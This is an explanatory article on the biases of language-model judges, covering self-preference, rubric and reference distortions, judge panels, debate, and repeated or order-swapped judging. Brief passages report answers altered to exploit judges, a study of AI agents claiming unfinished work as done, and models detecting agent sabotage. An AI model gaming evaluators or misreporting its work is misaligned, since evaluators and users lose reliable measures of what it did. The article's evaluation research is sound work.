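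| Judge | Programs | Simple instructions | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is alarming, but it is based on few mistakes, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on programs were correct. Some of its own failures were probably also harder to detect. When the researchers grouped the programs by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

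On the simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant self-preference. The difference between the two tests makes sense because checking for a comma is easy, while judging a program without running it requires working out what it does. In doing so, the judge may repeat the mistake it made when writing the program.

Self-preference can also affect rankings when the criteria are subjective. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than one would expect from its treatment of other models. For the small Gemma 3 4B, the difference was nearly 11 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative criteria, where answers lose points for meeting the criterion. These figures are less certain than those for programs because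 they rely on a majority vote of five models instead of a known right answer. But the five included a model related to each judge, so the figures probably understate self-preference.

A judge may also fail to apply a criterion at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed either the criterion or the answer and found that judges often gave the same verdict when it should have changed. A judge that gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite is not using the criterion, no matter when someone wrote it. Bagaria and colleagues could also partly predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the rubric alone, but this is weaker evidence of a problem, because some criteria are so easy that most answers will meet them.

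### What rubrics and reference answers distort

Developers often give a judge a reference answer, with or without a rubric. This also fixes part of the standard in advance, but it may commit the judge to one way of answering. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how references and rubrics help judges and how they distort judgments. The study used 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 types of task, with rubrics and references written by a language model. Another model then altered the weaker answers to exploit the reference or the rubric.

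The table shows the effect of the references on accuracy, in per cent.

| Judge | Original answers, no reference | Original answers, reference | Altered answers, no reference | Altered answers, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.5 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 | 76.3 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

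The references helped with ordinary answers but made judges easier to mislead. For DeepSeek-V3, the alterations lowered accuracy by 9.5 points without a reference and by 15.9 points with one. The drop without a reference may overstate the judge's errors, because the alterations may have improved some of the weaker answers enough that a verdict counted as wrong was right. The extra drop with a reference is better evidence that the judge relied on it too much.

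Rubrics changed accuracy less, by between −0.3 and +3.3 points on the original answers. On answers altered to exploit them, the rubrics lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points. A model wrote these rubrics, so the results do not contradict the large gains from human rubrics on RubricBench.

Li and colleagues then tried to trigger specific distortions, using human-written rubrics and references. The next table shows the percentage of creative writing texts whose score rose by at least 0.5 points, first without alteration and then after alterations aimed at three weaknesses.

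| Judge | No alteration | Made to resemble the reference | Exploits qualities the rubric omits | Exploits spill between criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15 | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 44 | 15 | 22 |
| QwQ 32B | 19 | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 53 | 18 | 34 |

Resemblance to the reference had the largest effect. The experiment shows that judges reward answers for resembling the reference, not that they penalize valid answers for being different. In a ranking, the result is the same, because a good story with an original plot loses to one that copies the reference. Even correct references can mislead judges in mathematics too. In 55% of flawed solutions rewritten in the style of the reference, GPT-4o mini missed an error it had previously found, compared with 8% of unaltered ones.

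The omitted qualities are like the unlisted defect in the headphones example. A judge with a rubric tends to stop looking for anything the rubric doesn't list. The form of the rubric seems to matter. In a role-playing task where the judge deducted points for specific faults, DeepSeek-V3 showed no sign of this weakness (2%, against 4% without alteration), but DeepSeek-R1 still did (25%, against 13%).

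Psychologists call it the halo effect when a judge's score on one criterion influences the score on another. For example, an impressive plot raises the score for dialogue, and the separate scores then carry little more information than one overall impression. The venture capital firm adopted separate assessments to prevent this, because a good product demonstration could lead its members to overrate the management team.

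Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are more vulnerable to these distortions. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B fit this pattern, but o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model, lost only 1.0 point on the altered pairs with a reference and 0.1 with a rubric.

### One criterion at a time or all together?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call is the closest a model can come to the independent assessments that Kahneman and colleagues recommend, because the judge does not see its score for plot when it scores dialogue. Separate calls also solve a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt even though the answer is the same.

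Judges can also miss faults when they check a long list of criteria at once. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with 20 separate faults, and judges that checked all the criteria together found at most about 15. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

Separate scoring does not remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues compared the two methods on the simple instructions, using nine openly available models, and found slightly stronger self-preference when the judge scored one criterion at a time. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer. The judge also still reads the same answer in every call, so a preference for that answer can affect every score. Having the judge compare two answers directly, with the same criteria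 in the prompt, produced much more self-preference than either method.

The choice therefore depends on which error is worse. Separate calls suit a long rubric whose criteria are easy to confuse, as long as someone measures how often they flag faults in answers that have none. A short list of objective checks can go into one prompt or, where possible, into ordinary code. For the other criteria, the developer can follow Kahneman's 1956 procedure and ask for an overall score after the individual ones. If the overall score is much lower, the answer may have a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

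## Does averaging several model judges cancel their biases?

Even with a fixed rubric, a judge's scores still reflect its biases. Averaging the scores of several judges may cancel some of this bias if the judges are biased in different directions. Committees and juries are partly based on this idea, and developers have applied it to panels of model judges.

### Why averaging works in people

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors estimated how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Many visitors were far off, but the guesses that were too high roughly balanced those that were too low.

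The Marquis de Condorcet had proved a similar result for voting in 1785, now called the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90%.

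The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than its individual voters when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. This can happen to model judges when an answer is written to mislead them, as on RubricBench.

Both results depend on independent errors. If a sign beside the ox had overstated its weight by 200 pounds, most guesses would have shifted upwards, and adding more guesses would not have corrected the average. Even among people, the benefit of averaging can be small. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites large analyses of professional forecasts in which a simple average was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random.

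### One judge's bias or everyone's

To see which biases averaging removes, it helps to split each judge's error into parts, as Arbuzov (2026) does in *Decision System Engineering*. In simplified form:

error = bias that all the judges share + the judge's own bias + noise

Averaging nine judges divides the effect of any one judge's own bias by nine. A bias they all share is the same in every score, so averaging doesn't change it. The table shows how this affects the score of an answer that deserves a 6 and contains a fabricated citation.

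| Effect of the citation on the nine judges | Average score |
|---|---|
| One judge adds 2 points | 6.2 |
| Five judges add 2 points and four subtract 2 | 6.2 |
| All nine judges add 2 points | 8.0 |

Opposite biases rarely cancel exactly, so a panel of judges can be more biased than its least biased member. Averaging the five judges in *Judging the Judges* would leave a preference for length of roughly 0.2, because most of them preferred longer answers. That is smaller than the bias of any judge that preferred longer answers, but larger than Claude's bias of 0.12 toward shorter ones.

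With majority voting, a bias shared by two of nine judges may not affect the result, but a bias shared by six can decide every close case.

### The effective number of votes

Most panels fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of k judges is then

variance = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

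For n independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, compared with nine if r were 0 and one if r were 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation raises the number towards 1 ÷ r, which is 2.56, so even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

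Noise and bias can have very different correlations in the same panel. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9, while their noise is independent. Averaging their scores cuts the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but leaves almost all of the bias, reducing it only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

The formula can also miss a bias completely, so a high effective number of votes does not prove that a panel is unbiased. Correlation measures whether the judges' errors rise and fall together from one item to the next. If all nine judges add 2 points to every answer and otherwise err independently, r is 0 and the formula gives nine votes, but the average is still 2 points too high.

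### Three small judges against GPT-4

In 2024, many developers used OpenAI's GPT-4 as their only judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere instead proposed a panel of three cheaper models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

In one test, the judges decided whether answers to factual questions agreed with a reference answer. The table shows how well the judges matched human annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

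| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. But little of this advantage came from voting. On the first two sets, every member of the panel beat GPT-4 alone, and the panel's kappa was only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone beat the panel. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its score, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

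The panel did more to even out the treatment of different models. Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's scores for various models departed from human scores. These departures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, each model that was also a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did. Averaging works well against this kind of bias because each judge favours a different model. However, if the judges were equally generous to every model, the standard deviation would not show it.

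### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the members of a larger panel are. The nine judges came from seven model families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had already labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The label most people had chosen counted as correct.

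Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated each judge's votes independently at those rates and took the majority. The table compares the simulated panel with the real one. It includes RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two answers.

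| Dataset | Mean correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy if independent (%) | Panel accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 94.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 91.7 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 96.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved by voting. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A unanimous vote is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

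Chain-of-thought prompting made the judges less independent. It raised the mean correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456, lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. A developer who finds that a prompt helps one judge still needs to test it on the panel.

More elaborate voting rules hardly helped. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and a method that infers each judge's error rates from its pattern of agreement with the others. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

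Part of that gap may come from difficulty rather than bias. The simulation treated items within each of the three levels as equally hard, but some items may confuse every model for reasons that human disagreement does not reflect. Sorting the MNLI items into ten levels instead of three raised the share of the gap explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%, which still left most of the gap unexplained. The experiment shows that the judges repeat each other's errors, but it does not show that a particular bias causes them. It did not plant irrelevant cues, and judges can also make the same mistake because they share an inability.

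Comparing a panel with the best single judge puts the panel at a disadvantage, because identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers. On MNLI, the nine judges' published error rates give an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge would be on average. The best judge also changed with the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI but was 3.7 points worse on MNLI. A developer with no labelled examples may do better with a panel, but one with a few hundred from the task can check whether a single judge is better and cheaper.

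*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result with scores instead of votes. On seven sets of items, the median score of three or four judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. The researchers again needed the labels to identify that judge.

### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the model panel, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to models. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

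Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100. These simulated annotators have no habits that persist from item to item, whereas ten colleagues with the same training might share many habits. The number of voters also differed, but this matters little because, by the formula, nine such annotators would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes.

How the study defined the right answer matters more. It used the majority label of the same people, so a misconception that most of them shared counted as correct rather than as a shared error. If all nine models rejected that misconception, the study would have counted nine correlated mistakes.

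Carelessness can also raise the human figure. Someone who clicks at random makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, which lowers the correlation without adding information. The effective number measures how similar the voters' errors are, but doesn't measure how many errors they make.

In a later study, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three kinds of task to 32 mostly newer models from ten providers. By Kohli's method, this much larger panel was still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The researchers also compared the models with people more directly, by measuring how closely the spread of the models' labels on each item matched the spread of all 100 human labels. The models matched the human spread about as closely as 2.3 randomly drawn people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

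Adding more judges to the panel would help little. Li and colleagues extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. The comparison uses human opinion as the standard, so it does not show that people are more often right.

### Do different model families help?

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent in Kohli's panel. Two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, while seven judges chosen at random from the nine were worth 2.09 on average.

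The difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger on RewardBench (0.109) than on MNLI (0.047), so family may matter more when judges compare answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models with the same developer or architecture were more likely to make the same mistake. More accurate models had more similar errors too, even when they came from different developers. Someone who picks the most accurate model from each developer may therefore end up with judges that fail on the same items.

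Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In every dataset, some replacements made the judges' errors more varied and the majority vote more accurate. When the researchers chose replacements for variety, they removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd, because the strong judges had been making the same errors as each other. When they instead chose replacements to make the vote more accurate, its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose and tested each panel on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

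Douven gives some reason to expect that such gains can carry over to new questions. In that study, 15 models estimated the probability of events from a prediction market. A simple weighted combination, fitted to 160 earlier questions, was more accurate on 94 later ones than any single model. Forecasting differs from grading, and probabilities carry more information than labels. But in both studies the improvement came from measuring how the models' errors were related, and choosing models from different developers is a poor substitute for measuring this.

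### When nearly every judge has the same bias

A panel can do little about some biases because most judges share them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote did not correct this tendency to accept comments. It caught 19.2% of the invalid ones, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself caught 53.5% but also rejected more valid comments.

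A different voting rule helped somewhat. When objections from any four of the 14 judges were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. This works because the judges all err towards approval, so an objection is more informative than an approval. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

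They made better use of human labels by correcting the total instead of the votes. If p is the true share of valid comments, a is the share of valid comments that a judge approves and b is the share of invalid comments it approves, then

approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. A model whose comments are 90% valid will get an approval rate of 93.9%. Anyone who knows the 96% and 75% rates can work backwards from 93.9% to 90%. Jain and colleagues estimated these two rates for all 14 judges, using human labels for five of the models that wrote the feedback. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. The method corrects a model's overall result but can't identify which comments are wrong.

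Other biases do shrink in a panel. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined up to five judges on sentiment and toxicity ratings. The average size of the bias fell with each added judge, and fell most with the second. Panels that also varied the prompt and the rating scale had less bias than those that varied only the model. These results are consistent with much of the bias being specific to individual judges or prompts. The gains level off once only the bias shared across the panel is left.

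Cues such as a claim about what most people think seem to affect many models. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models with four types of misleading cue, and none reached 91% accuracy on all four, though the errors include ordinary mistakes that the cues didn't cause. The models also had different weaknesses. Some older ones resisted false majorities and appeals to authority better than they resisted sycophancy. A second model can therefore be a useful check on the first if someone has tested it on the bias in question.

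The judges' scores alone may not reveal a shared bias. If nine judges all give a long answer a high mark, the answer may be good, or the judges may all be biased toward length. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from shared bias with a statistical model of the influences that the judges share. *VoirDire* (2026) argues that scores alone cannot identify which shared pattern reflects quality. It compares verdicts on the same item before and after a change to something irrelevant, such as formatting, then gives less weight to judges and patterns that respond to the change. This reduced the average error of scores by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges, and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks by up to 5.3 percentage points.

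For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's judges are likely to miss the same false statement, and checks their approvals in those cases against outside evidence.

### Should the judges confer?

Research on whether discussion makes people's combined estimates more accurate is mixed. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence made a crowd's estimates less accurate because people copied one another. Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging the conclusions of small discussion groups was more accurate than averaging the estimates of a large crowd of independent individuals. The order of steps may explain part of the difference, since people who commit to an estimate before talking bring their own information to the discussion.

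Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, gave this procedure to three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

1. Each model gave its own estimate and a short reason.
2. The three models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.
3. In most of the experiments, each model then gave a new estimate in private.

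The tasks were estimating the number of disks in a jar, rating 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, spotting sabotage in the records of AI agents, and forecasting World Cup results. In all four, the answer the three models agreed on was modestly more accurate than the average of their first answers. For the disks, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164.

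Only groups of different models gained from discussion, while three copies of one model gained nothing on either the disks or the papers. The best single model was often more accurate than the group, as Gemini was on the disks and the football and Claude was on the papers. But Gemini was the weakest of the three at spotting sabotage, so its results on one task would not have reliably predicted its results on the next.

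Rating papers is close to what a model judge does, but these experiments measured accuracy and did not plant biasing cues. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted such cues in *Judging with Many Minds*. One model judged a pair of answers, a second model criticised the verdict, and the first model then decided again. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them or added a claim about majority opinion.

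Debate made verdicts less consistent for every pairing of judge and critic. When GPT-4o mini judged alone, 79.3% of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. After one round with a copy of itself as critic, only 66.7% did, and further rounds did not restore the lost consistency. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But debate may just have made the verdicts noisier, because the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. A critic that objects even to correct verdicts will change some of them, even if the biasing cue has no influence.

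The critic's own bias mattered too. GPT-4o mini's consistency was 81.7% after one round and 83.1% after three with a critic whose internal design removed position bias. In another setup, a separate model read several independent verdicts and then gave its own or chose among them. On average, this was nearly as consistent as a single judge, and sometimes more consistent on position with larger groups.

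When debate appears to improve accuracy, the gain may come from one strong member. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) paired the small model Qwen3 4B with the stronger GLM-5.1. Debate raised accuracy by 24.3 points to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone. The software also counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the discussion.

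Models can also learn from one another during training. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a group of judges by having them poll each other, which reduced self-preference without human labels. Polling works for self-preference because the other judges don't share a judge's preference for its own answers. If every judge in the group favored long answers, they would agree with each other and polling would not correct the bias.

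A developer who wants judges to confer should therefore save their independent verdicts first, and should not require anyone to disagree. The discussion can be limited to items on which the judges differ. Verdicts given after the discussion no longer count as separate evidence. In the experiment with conference papers, the models' private ratings after discussion matched the agreed score exactly on 82 of the 100 papers. Only the saved verdicts can show whether the discussion corrected a mistake or spread one.

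## What is gained by asking the same judge twice?

A developer who has only one judge can still collect several verdicts by asking it again. People become slightly more accurate when their own repeated guesses are averaged. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had 428 people guess the answers to questions twice, and averaged each person's two guesses. Arbuzov reports that this average was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.11 different people if the second guess came immediately, and from 1.32 people if it came three weeks later. By the formula for effective votes, the errors in the two guesses had a correlation of about 0.80 with no delay and 0.52 after three weeks, leaving aside errors that everyone shares. Presumably people drew on different memories once they had forgotten their first guess.

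In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found that averaging a person's two guesses helped more when the person assumed the first was wrong before making the second. This is close to considering the opposite, except that the first guess still counts towards the final answer. A model judge that criticises its own verdict usually replaces it instead. If the judge is choosing between two answers and reverses its choice, averaging the two verdicts can only produce a tie.

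A model needs no three-week wait to forget its first answer. But the same model answers both times, so a bias from its training will be there both times too. How much a developer gains depends on what "asking twice" means:

- **Sampling the same prompt again** produces answers that differ only by chance.
- **Requesting several estimates in one reply** lets the model see its earlier estimates while it writes the later ones.
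- **Swapping the order of the answers** changes the prompt, which can cancel a bias as well as reduce noise.

### Sampling the same prompt again

Models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked each of three models to make the same eight estimates 30 times. The table shows the average error of a single answer, followed by the error of the 30 answers' average, both as a percentage of the true value.

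| Quantity | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 18.8 → 14.3 | 28.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 5.8 |
| Fuel a car uses in its lifetime | 42.2 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 13.1 | 88.0 → 85.8 |
| Units of blood donated per day | 20.1 → 9.4 | 17.2 → 1.1 | 64.7 → 54.8 |
| An online retailer's 2024 share price | 17.7 → 15.9 | 25.9 → 25.6 | 22.6 → 22.6 |

On this measure, the average can't do worse than a typical single answer, so only the size of the gain is informative. The gain was smallest for Claude. Averaging didn't improve its estimates of the share price because nearly all 30 were too low.

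In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with older models. They compared the median of 30 samples with the model's single answer at temperature zero, a setting that makes it nearly always pick the most probable token. The median was consistently among the best methods, while a few absurd estimates sometimes made the mean very inaccurate. The median also gave the most accurate forecast of Kamala Harris's vote share in each state in 2024, though the forecasts still leaned towards the Democrats overall.

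Verdicts on answers can vary between runs too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. A few very unstable pairs raised that average, and the median was only 4 to 6%. All the pairs were chosen to be close, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so position may have caused some of the changes.

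Yagubyan calculates that a developer needs 11 runs to have, on average, a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50 runs. That would make the verdict stable, but not necessarily right. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of easy, medium and misleading pairs, and picks the better answer in 90%, 60% and 30% of runs respectively. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right.

| Pairs | One run (%) | Majority of 3 (%) | Majority of 11 (%) |
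|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 60.0 | 64.8 | 75.3 |
| Misleading | 30.0 | 21.6 | 7.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

Voting raises accuracy by only 1 point here, at eleven times the cost, because it lowers accuracy on the misleading pairs, as it does in a panel. With fewer misleading pairs, the gain would be larger. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority vote of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run would be expected to, and for two models it beat the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling removed the variation between runs but lowered accuracy.

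Repeated judging may help less with newer judges because their verdicts may vary less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents that had left work unfinished admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have done the work. The judge assessed each of 774 cases eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so seven extra calls per case would have changed very few verdicts.

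A judge that always agrees with itself can still be badly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. On a scale of self-agreement where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.992. Yet position bias moved the first answer's share of wins 12.5 points away from an even split for Gemini and 19.2 points for Qwen. Self-agreement is not good evidence of accuracy either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) had models answer difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times. In one set of results on the science questions, 77% of the entries showed high self-agreement, and 48% of those were wrong.

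### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in one call is cheaper than making several calls. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether it also reduces bias. The main experiment used six configurations of recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, with the weights adding up to 1. The tasks covered anchoring, hindsight and three other well-known biases.

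One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%

The five estimates look like a small crowd, but they are really one answer with a range around it.

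Jhang registered 45 statistical tests in advance, some of which compared the two formats. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was an increase in error. In this test, the prompt told the model what had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 points. A likely reason is that a model asked for five estimates tends to spread them out, and no estimate can be above 100%. A judge asked for five scores might underrate an excellent answer in the same way. But the same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points, so the effect depends on the model.

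The results for anchoring were also mixed. On Jhang's index, 0 means that an irrelevant number has no effect and 1 means that estimates move as far as the number does. Taking five estimates lowered the index from about 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3 8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. These figures describe the samples, and Jhang did not treat them as confirmed effects.

A follow-up experiment on four models tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. In the base-rate problems, the model had to combine evidence with how common something was to begin with. In the framing problems, it had to calculate a combined success rate from either success rates or the equivalent failure rates. The table gives average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how much the answer changed with the wording.

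| Requested answer | Base-rate error | Framing error | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates made results worse on the base-rate problems and better on the framing problems. With weights, the improvement in framing error came mainly from Gemma 4. Without Gemma, the error would have been 2.8 points higher than with one estimate. Asking for weights raised all three figures by 2 to 4 points, but weighting those estimates instead of averaging them equally changed the figures by less than 0.1. The harm therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates that the model wrote.

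Calculating first worked best on every measure. Unlike essay grading, these problems have exact answers that a model can work out, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to judges.

### What swapping cancels

Swapping the order of the answers can remove a bias because the swap reverses the bias's direction. Suppose a short and a long answer both deserve a 6. The judge adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first and 1 point to the longer one.

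| Order | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 8 | 7 |
| Long answer first | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |

Each answer gets the position bonus once, so the bonus raises both averages by 1 point and cancels. The long answer is longer in both orders, so it keeps its extra point. Swapping can therefore remove position bias but not a preference for length, as Arbuzov explains. The position bias cancels exactly only if the bonus is the same size in both orders.

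Many developers record only which answer won, and call a tie when the two orders disagree. In this example, the short answer wins one comparison and the long answer wins the other, so the rule correctly produces a tie. But if the bonuses were reversed, with 1 point for position and 2 for length, the long answer would win 8 to 7 when it came second and 9 to 6 when it came first. Because the two orders agree, the long answer would be recorded as the winner, entirely because of its length.

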